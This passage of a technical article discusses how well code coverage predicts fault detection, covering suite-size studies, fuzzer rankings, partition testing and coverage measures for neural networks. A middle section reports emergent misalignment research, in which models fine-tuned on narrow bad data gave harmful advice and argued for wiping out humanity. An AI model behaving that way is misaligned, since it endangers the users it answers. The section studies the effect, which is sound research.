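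### Why fixing suite size misleads

Chen and colleagues examined why these four studies disagreed. Their team included Holmes, Gopinath and Just, so they were partly reviewing their own work. They conclude that drawing random test suites of a fixed size is a poor way to judge coverage, because of both how people write tests and how the correlation behaves.

The number of tests is a poor measure of effort. A programmer can put twenty checks into one test or split them into twenty tests without changing what the suite detects. Gopinath adds that copying every test doubles the size of a suite without finding anything new. Programmers also write tests to cover a new feature, a repaired bug or an untested branch, not to reach a set number.

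Holding suite size constant can hide some of the benefit of measuring coverage. If a programmer uses a coverage report to write 30 tests for code that no test has run, the suite grows, its coverage rises and it detects more faults. A researcher who compares only suites of equal size removes this improvement from the data. The remaining differences in coverage come from chance.

A correlation that falls when size is fixed therefore doesn't show that size was the real cause. It could also fall if larger suites detected more faults because they covered more code, or if good programmers wrote more tests, with better coverage and better checks. Chen and colleagues point out that the correlations alone can't separate these explanations.

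There is also a mathematical limit on the correlations Papadakis and colleagues could find, because they compared a score that can take many values with a yes/no outcome, whether a suite detects a fault. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, and a yes/no outcome can't follow a sloping line closely. Even if every suite above some score detected the fault and every suite below that score missed it, the correlation would be less than 1.

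If the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and a share *p* of the suites detect the fault, the largest possible correlation is

*r*ₘₐₓ = exp(−*z*²/2) / √(2π*p*(1 − *p*))

where *z* is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *p*. For *p* = 0.5, *z* is 0 and the limit is 0.80. For *p* = 0.1 or 0.9, *z* is 1.28 or −1.28 and the limit is 0.58, which researchers would usually call moderate even though the score predicts detection perfectly. For *p* = 0.01 or 0.99, the limit is 0.27.

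Fixing the suite size often pushes *p* towards 0 or 1. If *K* of the *N* available tests detect a fault, a random suite of *n* tests misses it only if all *n* come from the other *N* − *K*. The probability of detection is therefore

*p* = 1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*)/C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. A fault known as Closure-100, in the JavaScript compiler, has 6,068 available tests, of which 23 detect it. A suite with 10% of the tests has about a 0.9 chance of leaving out any one of the 23, so it misses all of them with a probability of about 0.9²³, or 0.09. It detects the fault 91% of the time.

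The table below lists the correlations that Chen and colleagues observed for this fault using mutation scores, alongside the limits that follow from the two formulas.

| Share of the 6,068 tests in each suite | Probability of detection | Largest possible correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 15% | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

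The observed correlation falls by almost three quarters from the top row to the bottom, but it stays between 55% and 59% of the maximum possible for each row. Nearly all of the fall therefore comes from the lower maximum. Chen and colleagues warn against using this ratio as a corrected correlation, because the exact maximum depends on how the scores are distributed. But the ratio does show that correlations of 0.12 and 0.45 can describe much the same relationship.

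In a more extreme case, 1,998 tests (42% of those available) detect a fault in JFreeChart, so practically every suite of the sizes tried finds it, and the fixed-size correlation is recorded as 0.00. A fault in the Commons Lang library is detected by only one test, and its correlation was higher at fixed sizes (0.57 to 0.70) than when size varied (0.39). If suite size were producing a false correlation, holding size constant should have lowered the correlation for this fault too.

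This limit doesn't explain the low correlations that Inozemtseva and Holmes found, because they used Kendall's τ to correlate coverage with the share of thousands of mutants killed, which can take many values. The objections to suite size as a measure of effort still apply to their experiment, and so does the problem that random suites of equal size are very similar. Their low correlations are real, but they describe random samples of existing tests, and few programmers build suites that way.

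### Choosing tests by coverage

Chen and colleagues propose a comparison that builds test suites to maximise coverage, without fixing the number of tests in advance. They used the 231 Java faults and the developers' tests for those programs. For each fault, they picked tests in random order and kept a test only if it covered something new, until no remaining test could add coverage. They repeated this 100 times. At every step, they compared the suite's chance of detecting the fault with that of a purely random suite with the same number of tests.

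On average, the suites chosen by coverage detected more faults than random suites of the same size. They also did at least as well as suites of the same size chosen to kill mutants. This supports using coverage to guide the choice of tests, at least when the tests already exist and have good oracles. A programmer who writes new tests only to meet a coverage target may leave out the checks, and this experiment doesn't measure how well those tests would work.

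Coverage stopped being useful well before the selected tests had found all the faults. Once a suite covered everything that the developers' tests could cover, coverage could not help in choosing further tests. Mutants were still useful for choosing them, and the best results came from selecting by coverage first and then by mutants.

Chen and colleagues found the same limit when they took test suites that detected a fault and kept only enough tests to preserve coverage. The smaller suites lost a substantial part of their ability to detect the fault. When they instead kept enough tests to preserve the mutation score, most suites could still detect it. The Google example, where pruning by coverage would remove the one useful test, is therefore not a rare exception.

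### Probabilistic coupling

A test suite can run a faulty line and still miss the fault, so it would help to know how much a given test goal contributes to detecting a given fault. Chen and colleagues propose a measure for this, called probabilistic coupling. For a fault *f* and a test goal *g*, it is the probability that a test detects *f* if it meets *g*:

coupling(*g*, *f*) = (tests that meet *g* and detect *f*) / (tests that meet *g*)

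They illustrate it with four tests, four goals and one fault. The matrix below gives the same coupling values as theirs.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the fault | yes | no | no | no | |
| Meets goal 1 | yes | no | no | no | 1 |
| Meets goal 2 | yes | yes | no | no | 0.5 |
| Meets goal 3 | no | no | yes | no | 0 |
| Meets goal 4 | no | no | no | no | 0 |

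Every test that meets goal 1 detects the fault, as do half of the tests that meet goal 2. None of the tests that meet goal 3 detect it, so that goal scores 0. Chen and colleagues also give 0 to goal 4, which no test meets. They take the highest value in the column, here 1, as the coupling between the whole list of goals and the fault. They don't use an average because most goals in a large program have nothing to do with any particular fault, and the average would mostly reflect those goals.

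The routine that divides a total by a count has only one statement. If 20 tests run it and only one uses a count of zero, the coupling between that statement and the fault is 0.05, so full coverage would be weak evidence that the routine is safe. If the code had a separate branch for a count of zero, every test that took this branch would use the dangerous input, and the coupling between the branch and a fault in handling zero could be close to 1.

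For the 231 faults, the highest coupling between the coverage goals and the fault came close to the detection rate of suites with full coverage. Mutants generally had a higher coupling. Calculating the coupling also takes much less computation than drawing thousands of suites, but a team can do it only for known faults. The result also depends on the tests available. Adding 20 more tests with ordinary counts would lower the coupling in the division example from 0.05 to 0.025 without any change to the program or the fault.

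### Coverage and the ranking of fuzzers

Researchers also use coverage to compare testing tools, especially fuzzers. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes or similar errors. Bugs are rare, so two fuzzers may both find none, in which case researchers often prefer the one that covered more code.

Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) tested the practice of comparing fuzzers by coverage in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*. They ran 10 fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours and found a very strong correlation between the code a fuzzer covered and the number of bugs it found. But they found no strong agreement between ranking the fuzzers by coverage and ranking them by bugs found.

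Coverage can correlate strongly with the number of bugs found even when the fuzzer with the most coverage doesn't find the most bugs. Suppose three fuzzers cover 5,000, 9,900 and 10,000 branches and find 3, 12 and 10 bugs. The correlation is 0.97, mainly because the first fuzzer is far behind on both measures, but the second fuzzer finds more bugs than the third despite covering fewer branches. Someone choosing a fuzzer usually has to decide between the two good ones, and the overall correlation is little help with that choice.

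Some of the disagreement may come from the bug counts. If a fuzzer finds only a few bugs in a day, luck can change its rank, so two rankings by bugs found might also disagree. Run length also matters, since Böhme and colleagues found that results after one hour did not strongly agree with results after 23 hours. Coverage is therefore a reasonable way to spot a poor fuzzer, but a small lead in coverage is weak evidence that one fuzzer finds more bugs than another.

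### Automatically written tests and AI-written code

Just and colleagues also measured how well automatically generated unit tests detect real faults. They used three generators to produce 35,141 test suites for the repaired versions of their Java programs, then ran each suite on the matching faulty version. About 20% of the suites detected the fault, and together they detected 198 of the 357 faults.

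| Generator and its aim | Average tests per suite | Suites that detected the fault | Faults detected by at least one suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSuite, aiming for branch coverage | 21 | 21.1% | 156 of 352 |
| EvoSuite, aiming to kill mutants | 171 | 24.1% | 152 of 350 |
| JCrasher, aiming to make the program crash | 47,928 | 0.6% | 2 of 350 |

JCrasher's suites had over 2,000 times as many tests as the EvoSuite suites that aimed for branch coverage, but they detected almost none of the faults. The number of tests mattered far less here than the oracle, the check that decides whether a test passes. JCrasher's tests fail only when the program crashes, and most of these faults produce a wrong answer instead. EvoSuite records what the program returns, and its tests fail if the answer later changes.

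EvoSuite had an advantage in this experiment because it took its expected answers from the repaired program. If it had used the faulty version, it could have recorded wrong answers as correct, and its tests would then have passed on the faulty code and failed on the repaired code. The same risk arises when a language model writes tests and works out the expected answers from the code instead of from a description of what the code should do. Such tests could reach 100% coverage and pass every time without revealing the fault.

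The same weakness matters when people use unit tests to grade code written by a language model, because they commonly accept the code if it passes every test. In the 258 pairs where the test that exposed the fault added no statement coverage, the faulty program had passed a suite with the same coverage, so high coverage would not have helped anyone relying on that suite notice the fault.

Tests can also reject correct code. If a task requires only an error message for a negative fare, a test that checks for the exact words "invalid fare" will fail a program that prints "fare cannot be negative". Just and colleagues had to discard generated tests that failed on the repaired program, including some that depended on the time of day or on random numbers. A coverage report can't reveal these mistakes, because a test that wrongly rejects a program may run the same lines as one that correctly accepts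 it.

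## When covering a part predicts its faults, and why neural networks differ

Test suites chosen by coverage found more known faults than random suites of the same size, but suites with full coverage still missed many. A theory from the 1980s and 1990s helps explain both results. It treats coverage as a way to sort a program's inputs into groups and run at least one test from each. With branch coverage, for example, one group contains every input that makes a particular decision true. A passing test is good evidence about the rest of its group only if the program behaves the same way on all of them.

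### One test from each group

A program's failure rate, θ, is the share of inputs on which it fails. If a tester divides the inputs into *k* groups, each group has its own failure rate, from θ₁ to θₖ. (Probabilistic coupling is the same rate for a single known fault, estimated from the available tests.) One random test from each group misses every failure only if all *k* tests pass, so the probability of finding at least one failure is

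1 − Π(1 − θᵢ)

where Π is the product over all the groups. A tester who ignores the groups and draws *n* tests at random from all inputs finds a failure with probability

1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

Suppose 1% of inputs take a certain branch and the code there is wrong for every one of them, while the rest of the program works. Inputs that take the branch have a failure rate of 1 and the others have a failure rate of 0, so one test from each group is certain to find a failure (1 − 0 × 1 = 1). Two tests chosen at random from all inputs find one with probability 1 − 0.99², or about 2%.

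The advantage disappears if failures occur evenly across the inputs. Both groups then have a failure rate of 1%, and two grouped tests find a failure with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, which is again about 2%.

Grouping can also make testing worse. A program might have 99 rare branches that together receive 1% of inputs and work perfectly, and a main branch that receives the other 99% and fails on one in a hundred of those. With one test per branch, only one of the 100 tests runs the main branch, so the probability of finding a failure is 1%. With 100 random tests, the probability is 1 − (1 − 0.0099)¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

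*Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991) analyses when grouping helps and when it hurts, and shows that it never does worse than random testing if all the groups are the same size and get the same number of tests. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) describes a more general rule, which gives each group a number of tests in proportion to its size. Only this rule guarantees that grouping does at least as well as random testing wherever the failures are. In the last example, it would give the main branch 99 of the 100 tests. Branch coverage gives no such guarantee, because it counts every branch once, however many inputs take it.

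Duran and Ntafos (1984) compared partition testing with random testing by simulation and found surprisingly little difference. Hamlet and Taylor (1990) repeated their work in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*. In one run, each of 25 groups of inputs had a 2% chance of being one where the program failed on nearly all inputs. In the other groups, it failed on fewer than 5%. One test per group found a failure 75% of the time, compared with 66% for 25 random tests. In the case Duran and Ntafos studied, 32 random tests were as good as 25 partition tests.

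These simulated programs failed on about 4% of inputs, far more than released software should. Groups with many failures were as likely to be large as small. When Hamlet and Taylor made such groups smaller, so that random tests seldom reached them, the gap widened to 71% against 48%. They conclude that grouping helps when testers have some idea where the failures are. They recommend extra tests for code that the least experienced programmer wrote, code that has failed before and code changed late in the project.

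There is reason to expect some small groups of inputs to fail often in ordinary software, because a programmer can mistype a line in a rare branch as easily as in a common one. Suppose a program has one branch for 1% of inputs and another for 99%, and one of them is completely wrong, with equal probability for each. Testing one input from each branch always finds the failure. Testing two inputs chosen at random from all inputs finds it 2% of the time if the rare branch is wrong and 99.99% of the time if the common one is, or 51% on average. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) also defends grouping, and its abstract describes some earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of grouping as incorrect.

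The formulas assume that each input belongs to only one group, but many coverage goals overlap. For example, every input runs a program's first statement. Hamlet and Taylor therefore treat each combination of statements as a separate group, which makes the groups for statement coverage fairly similar to those for path coverage.

### Why groups work in ordinary code

Inputs that run the same code often succeed or fail together. The fare mutant that adds 10 instead of subtracting it miscalculates every fare that reaches that line, so one test of the line with a good oracle is enough to catch it. But in the averaging routine, a passing test with a count of 3 is no evidence that the routine handles a count of zero correctly.

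Testers can't expect perfect groups even in ordinary software. Hamlet and Taylor illustrate this with a program that sorts triangles into types such as equilateral and isosceles. Suppose a tester groups the triangles by their correct type and the type the program prints. Every triangle in a group then passes or fails with the others, so one test from each group would show whether the program is correct. But to form the groups, the tester would first have to know whether the program calls any isosceles triangle equilateral, which is what the tests were meant to find out.

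Coverage is also more useful when programmers can trace a failure to a particular part of the program. A programmer who sees a wrong fare can follow the calculation to the faulty line and check whether any test had run it.

A specification gives the right answer for each test and lets testers group inputs without relying on the code. If the railway's rules mention students, a tester will check the student case even if the programmer forgot it.

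Repairs need to stay local too. Changing the discount for high fares shouldn't affect low fares, so earlier tests of them still count as evidence. If any repair could alter any behaviour, the old test results might not hold for the repaired program.

### Looking for groups in a neural network

A neural network meets these conditions much less well. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (2021), Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues point out that a programmer writes a program's logic explicitly in its code, while a network's logic is only implicit.

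The closest thing to a path through a network is the pattern of neurons that are on (passing a positive number to the next layer) or off (passing zero) for a given input. A network with 300 such neurons has 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), though many of them never occur. Even inputs with the same pattern can get different answers, because the output scores still change linearly with the input, and the score for "cat" can overtake the score for "dog".

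Grouping images by what they show doesn't solve the problem either. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed slightly so that a network gets it wrong. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a picture of a green traffic light that a network classifies as red after one pixel is changed. A person would put both pictures in the same group. Aghababaeyan and colleagues note that most adversarial examples are unrealistic, so they don't show how often a network fails on ordinary photographs. But they do show that a correct answer for one image doesn't guarantee a correct answer for another that looks the same.

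Failures are also hard to trace to separate faults. If a network mislabels 400 photographs, nobody can say whether it has 400 faults or four. Aghababaeyan and colleagues estimate the number by clustering mislabelled images that have similar features and similar wrong answers, then counting each cluster as one fault. This is better than counting the same problem hundreds of times, but it assumes that similar mistakes have the same cause. It also doesn't identify which weights to change.

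Most tasks given to neural networks have no complete specification. The railway's rules determine the fare for every passenger, but no rule lists the arrangements of pixels that show a pedestrian. Huang and colleagues therefore define an error as a disagreement with a human judge. This works for images that somebody has looked at. For other images, testers often rely on the weaker rule that a tiny change to an image shouldn't change its label.

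### How many images one test can vouch for

A 28 × 28 greyscale image, the size used in a well-known collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. If each pixel can take 256 shades, there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸.

Ordinary programs can have huge numbers of inputs too. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3 × 10³⁸. But a programmer who reads the averaging routine can see that it treats nearly all inputs alike and that zero is the exception. Reading a neural network's weights doesn't reveal the exceptions in this way.

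Testing a network on one image can show that it labels other images correctly if there is a limit on how fast its output can change. The network's lead on an image is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, so the network is correct as long as the lead is positive. Brightness is measured from 0 to 1, and the distance between two images is the largest change in any pixel. A number *L* is a Lipschitz bound if moving a distance *d* can never change the lead by more than *L* × *d*.

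Suppose *L* is 10 and a test image has a lead of 1. Changing each pixel by less than 0.1 reduces the lead by less than 1, so every image within that distance gets the same label. In general, the safe distance is the lead divided by *L*. If the network labels the test image correctly, it also labels every image within the safe distance correctly, provided that such changes are too small to alter what the image shows.

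With this way of measuring distance, the ball is a box that extends 0.1 in each direction, so it is 0.2 wide. Five boxes cover one pixel's range from black to white. Two pixels need 5 × 5 boxes, and *n* pixels need 5ⁿ.

| Number of inputs | Boxes needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25 |
| 5 | 3,125 |
| 20 | about 95 trillion |
| 784 | about 10⁵⁴⁸ |

Larger boxes don't help enough. Even if two boxes covered each pixel's whole range, 784 pixels would need 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶. Huang and colleagues describe a method that takes one test from each box. If the boxes are small enough for the network's Lipschitz bound, the tests amount to a proof. The table shows why the method is practical for a few inputs but not for images.

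Most of the possible images look like random noise, and a tester might reasonably ignore them. Real photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. But even if they varied in only 20 independent ways, the tester would have to identify those 20 ways and then, by the same calculation, run 95 trillion tests.

### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region, instead of testing samples. For example, a verifier might try to prove that every image in the region gets the label "7". It then proves this, finds an image that gets a different label, or runs out of time.

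Many verifiers first calculate the range of values that each neuron can take. If two neurons each produce a value between 0 and 1, the difference between them must lie between −1 and 1. These ranges include every possible value, but they can be too wide. If both neurons copy the same pixel, the difference is always 0, but the calculation still gives −1 to 1. When the ranges are too wide for a proof, the verifier splits the region into smaller ones, or checks the cases where a neuron is on and where it is off separately. Each split can double the number of cases.

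Huang and colleagues report that exact verification is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Progress therefore depends on methods that work well on the networks people care about. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which seven tools attempted 25 sets of verification problems.

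| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What a tool must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision) | 13,000 | 5 | One of ten properties of the advice |
| safeNLP (classifies sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | All points in a box around a sentence's variants get the right class |
| Small vision transformers (classify images) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Changes of up to 1/255 in each pixel don't alter the label |
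| VGG-16 (classifies images) | 138 million | about 150,000 | Changes to chosen pixels, from one to all of them, don't alter the label |

Verifying a neural network is much easier when it has few inputs and clear requirements, as the ACAS Xu networks do. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, the proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2025 contest allowed 116 seconds for each proof.

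Transformers are common in modern AI, but the organisers of that problem set had to shrink their vision transformers to two or three layers, and the resulting networks classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. VGG-16 is much larger, but fewer than half of the competing teams voted to include it in the main contest. A language model with 70 billion parameters is about 500 times larger than VGG-16. Kaulen and colleagues call the verification of neural networks "an open problem".

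A successful proof gives testers a group of inputs that the system handles the same way. But for image networks, the group usually contains only tiny changes to one picture. A proof that a photograph of a pedestrian keeps its label when each pixel changes by 1/255 is no evidence of how the network will label a photograph of the same person from behind.

### Neurons with several jobs

A coverage goal is most informative when the part it refers to does one job, but neurons often do several. Researchers have found single neurons in image networks that respond to unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

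This can be an efficient way to use a limited number of neurons. Suppose a network has four neurons and represents each feature of an image by turning on two of them. Four neurons make six pairs, so the network can represent six features, as long as only one is present at a time. Each neuron helps represent three of the six features.

One image that turns on neurons 1 and 2 and another that turns on neurons 3 and 4 would together achieve 100% neuron coverage but test only two of the six features. With 100 neurons there are 4,950 pairs, so 50 images could turn on every neuron while testing about 1% of the features. Real networks are less tidy, but the example shows how tests can turn on every neuron and still leave most of what the network has learned untested.

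### Repairs that break something else

Shared weights also make it hard to fix one fault without changing other behaviour. A simple detector might score an object as 0.4 × redness + 0.4 × octagon shape, where each feature runs from 0 to 1, and report a stop sign if the score exceeds 0.5. A faded stop sign with a redness of 0.2 and a perfect octagon shape scores 0.48, so the detector misses it. An octagonal clock with no red scores 0.4, so the detector correctly ignores it.

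A developer then retrains the detector on the faded sign. Training raises each weight in proportion to the feature it multiplies, so one step might add 0.03 to the weight for redness and 0.15 to the weight for shape. This fixes the mistake, because the faded sign now scores 0.2 × 0.43 + 0.55, or about 0.64. But the clock now scores 0.55, so the detector reports it as a stop sign.

A programmer could instead add a rule that applies only to faded red octagons, without affecting the clock. The detector could also get both objects right, for example with weights of 0.8 for redness and 0.4 for shape, and retraining on the sign and the clock together could find such weights. Developers therefore mix old examples with new ones, but this protects only the kinds of behaviour that the old examples represent.

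### Narrow training with broad effects

A more serious example comes from fine-tuning, the common practice of training a finished language model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure computer code, it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some answers told users to electrocute themselves, and others suggested violence as a way to make quick money or argued for wiping out humanity. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

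Later researchers produced the same effect in many other models, using training data such as bad advice and even examples that look harmless individually. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured how widely the effect varies. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 narrow datasets and compared each model's behaviour before and after. Their 3,202 test items covered eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out items on the same subject as the training data.

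The score for each behaviour is the increase in bad answers divided by the largest increase possible. If a model gave bad answers 20% of the time before training and 60% afterwards, the score would be 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The table shows the average scores, along with changes in capability and in the share of coherent answers. The capability figure is the average of three tests, which cover science knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

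| Model | Misalignment score | Change in capability (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

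The misalignment came from the bad answers in the training data, not from fine-tuning alone. For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained the models on the same questions with good answers, and the misalignment scores stayed near zero. For Ministral-3-14B, part of the high score may come from lost ability instead of a change in behaviour.

The result for Qwen3.8-27B shows that the effect isn't inevitable, but that result may depend on the training method. Domingues and colleagues adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and in Qwen3.8-27B those weights applied to only some of the parts they applied to in the other models. They also trained each combination of model and dataset only once and used two language models to grade the answers, so small differences between models may not be reliable.

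The experiment also shows that a short list of tests can miss a broad change. Many studies of emergent misalignment use the same eight questions from the original work. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a score of 0.00 on those questions, but discrimination increased by 0.18 on the larger test. The eight questions indicated the overall amount of misalignment well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but were much less informative about its type. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical results on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

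Researchers have started to look for the cause inside the models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared neuron activations before and after narrow training. Activations for the training questions and for unrelated questions shifted in overlapping directions, which suggests that the same internal change affected both. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines attention heads, the components of a language model that combine information from different words, and identifies three locations that recur in separately fine-tuned models.

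The cause may therefore be partly local even though the effects are broad, so developers might be able to repair a model by correcting a few components. The finding is less useful for coverage, because a tester needs to know which parts matter before seeing the failure, and the researchers found these locations by studying models they already knew were misaligned.

### Interactions and missing code

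Ordinary software doesn't always meet the conditions for useful coverage either. Hamlet and Taylor describe missing logic, such as the averaging routine's lack of a check for zero, as the most common programming mistake. Other failures come from parts that work separately but not together. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program supplied thrust data in pound-force seconds and another treated the numbers as newton-seconds. Tests could cover every line of both programs without revealing the mismatch. Repairs can also break other features, so programmers rerun old tests after a change.

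The difference is therefore partly one of degree, but programmers can limit these problems in ways that developers of neural networks mostly can't. Programmers can divide a program into modules that exchange only certain data, and use tools to trace which code a change could affect. After the orbiter failed, investigators identified the mismatched units, and a programmer could have fixed the error with a single conversion. In a typical neural network, a weight in an early layer can affect every output, and developers can't tell from the design which behaviours depend on it.

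Some networks are also easier to test than some programs. ACAS Xu has only five inputs and has written requirements, so engineers can prove how it behaves across whole regions of inputs. They may not be able to do this for a large program in which hundreds of functions change the same data. Coverage is least reliable for large networks that accept photographs or free text, because the inputs are too varied to group reliably and nobody can fully specify the right answers.

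## How coverage is defined inside a neural network

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, compared line coverage with neuron coverage on fifteen neural networks, three for each of five tasks. They ran ten randomly chosen test inputs through each network and set the threshold for neuron coverage at 0.75.

| Task | Line coverage | Neuron coverage of the three networks |
|---|---|---|
| Reading handwritten digits | 100% | 25.7% to 33.1% |
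| Classifying photographs | 100% | 0.3% to 1.5% |
| Steering a car | 100% | 2.5% to 3.9% |
| Detecting malicious PDF files | 100% | 17.3% to 19.8% |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | 100% | 10.0% to 28.6% |

For most of the networks, a single input was enough to reach 100% line coverage. Pei and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage is a much better measure of how thorough the tests are. Their figures confirm that line coverage is useless here, but a low score doesn't make neuron coverage a good measure. For example, the share of all possible photographs that a tester has tried would be even lower, but it wouldn't be a useful measure.

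Researchers measure coverage inside a network on the assumption, stated by Huang and colleagues, that high coverage suggests the tests have exercised more of the network's behaviour and left fewer bugs undetected. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) describe a similar assumption in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, but their experiments gave it little support. Researchers have proposed many measures based on this assumption, and a very small network can show how each one works and what it can miss.

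### A network with three neurons

The network takes one number *x* between 0 and 1 and has three neurons:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x* − 0.50)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x* − 0.51)

*h*₃ = ReLU(*x* − 0.52)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's score is *s* = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, and the network raises an alarm if *s* exceeds 0.005. Suppose it should never raise an alarm, so every alarm is a failure.

Up to *x* = 0.50 all three neurons are off and the score is 0. Between 0.50 and 0.51 only *h*₁ is on, and the score rises to 0.01. Then *h*₂ turns on and brings the score back to 0 at 0.52. Above 0.52 the three neurons cancel exactly. The network therefore fails for *x* between 0.505 and 0.515, which is 1% of its inputs.

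Suppose also that its developers trained it on the 51 inputs 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 1. The score is 0 for all of them, so the training data did not reveal the fault.

### Neuron coverage

For a set of neurons *N*, a test suite *T* and a threshold *t*, neuron coverage is

NC(*T*) = (number of neurons whose output exceeds *t* on at least one test in *T*) / |*N*|

where |*N*| is the number of neurons. It imitates statement coverage. Pei and colleagues compare a neuron to a program statement because each takes the results of earlier steps and passes a new result to later ones. They claim that neuron coverage gives a good estimate of how many of the network's learned rules the tests have exercised.

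In the three-neuron network, the single test *x* = 0.9 gives neuron outputs of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.38. All three are above the threshold of 0, so neuron coverage is 100%. The score is 0, so the test passes.

Pei and colleagues support their claim with pairs of digit images run through LeNet-5, a network with 268 neurons. Each image activated about 84 of them. Two images of the same digit had 74 active neurons in common on average, and two images of different digits had 46. Different digits therefore tend to activate different sets of neurons, but the sets still overlap by more than half, as one would expect if many neurons have several functions.

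The score also depends heavily on the threshold. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, measured neuron coverage on language models, including Meta's Llama-2. On the same texts, Llama-2's coverage was 97% with a threshold of 0.25 and 37% with 0.75.

Where layers had different output ranges, Pei and colleagues rescaled each layer's outputs for each input, so that the smallest became 0 and the largest became 1. In the three-neuron network, *x* = 0.53 gives 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, while *x* = 0.98 gives 0.48, 0.47 and 0.46. After rescaling, both become 1, 0.5 and 0. The third neuron's output is never larger than the others, so no test could cover it with a threshold of 0.75. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, criticise this rescaling because the same rescaled value can mean different things for different inputs.

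### Sections and boundaries

Ma and colleagues instead run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest output. They divide that range into *k* equal sections. *k*-multisection neuron coverage is the share of sections that the tests reach:

KMNC(*T*, *k*) = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (*k* × |*N*|)

Outputs outside the training range count towards neuron boundary coverage. If *U* neurons go above their highest training output on some test and *L* neurons go below their lowest, then

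NBC(*T*) = (*U* + *L*) / (2 × |*N*|)

Strong neuron activation coverage uses only the upper end, *U*/|*N*|. These measures resemble the common practice in software testing of dividing an input's range into bands, trying a value from each, and then trying values beyond the ends. Ma and colleagues claim that higher coverage potentially indicates a higher chance of detecting defects, but they add that a rise in coverage doesn't necessarily mean the tests will detect new defects.

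With *k* = 10, each section of *h*₁ is 0.05 wide. The ten tests 0.53, 0.58, …, 0.98 give *h*₁ the values 0.03, 0.08, …, 0.48, one in each section. The tests also cover every section of *h*₂ and *h*₃, so coverage is 100%, and all ten pass.

Finer sections would expose this fault. With *k* = 100, the second and third sections of *h*₁ correspond exactly to the failing inputs, so full coverage would require a failing test. Full coverage would also require at least 100 tests, and a tester who tried 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on would find the fault without looking at any neurons. In a network with many inputs, filling each neuron's sections separately leaves most combinations untried.

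Full coverage is also hard to reach when the sections are fine. Ma and colleagues ran 10,000 ordinary test images through three digit-reading networks and reached 65% to 70% of the sections with *k* = 1,000, and 37% to 40% with *k* = 10,000. A failure could lie entirely in the sections the images did not reach. The measure also doesn't help to choose between individual tests. *DeepGini* (2019) points out that nearly every test gets the same score, because one input usually lands in one section of each neuron.

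Boundary coverage is 0% in the three-neuron network for any set of tests, even one that includes the failing input 0.51, because ReLU never outputs a negative number and no valid input exceeds 1, the largest training input. If the largest training input had been 0.90, the test *x* = 0.95 would push all three neurons above their training range. That test passes, and on its own it would give 100% strong neuron activation coverage.

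Ma and colleagues call the region outside the training range the corner-case region, but ordinary inputs reach it quite often. They recorded the range of each neuron in the digit networks on 60,000 training images, then tested the networks on 10,000 more. If both sets come from the same source, a neuron's highest output over all 70,000 images has a one in seven chance of coming from a test image. Strong neuron activation coverage should then be about 14%, and Ma and colleagues measured 13.5% and 14.9% on two of the networks. Those scores reflect the relative sizes of the two image sets and are not evidence that the test images were unusual. The third network scored 38.5%, far above 14%, so something else must affect its score as well.

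### The most active neurons

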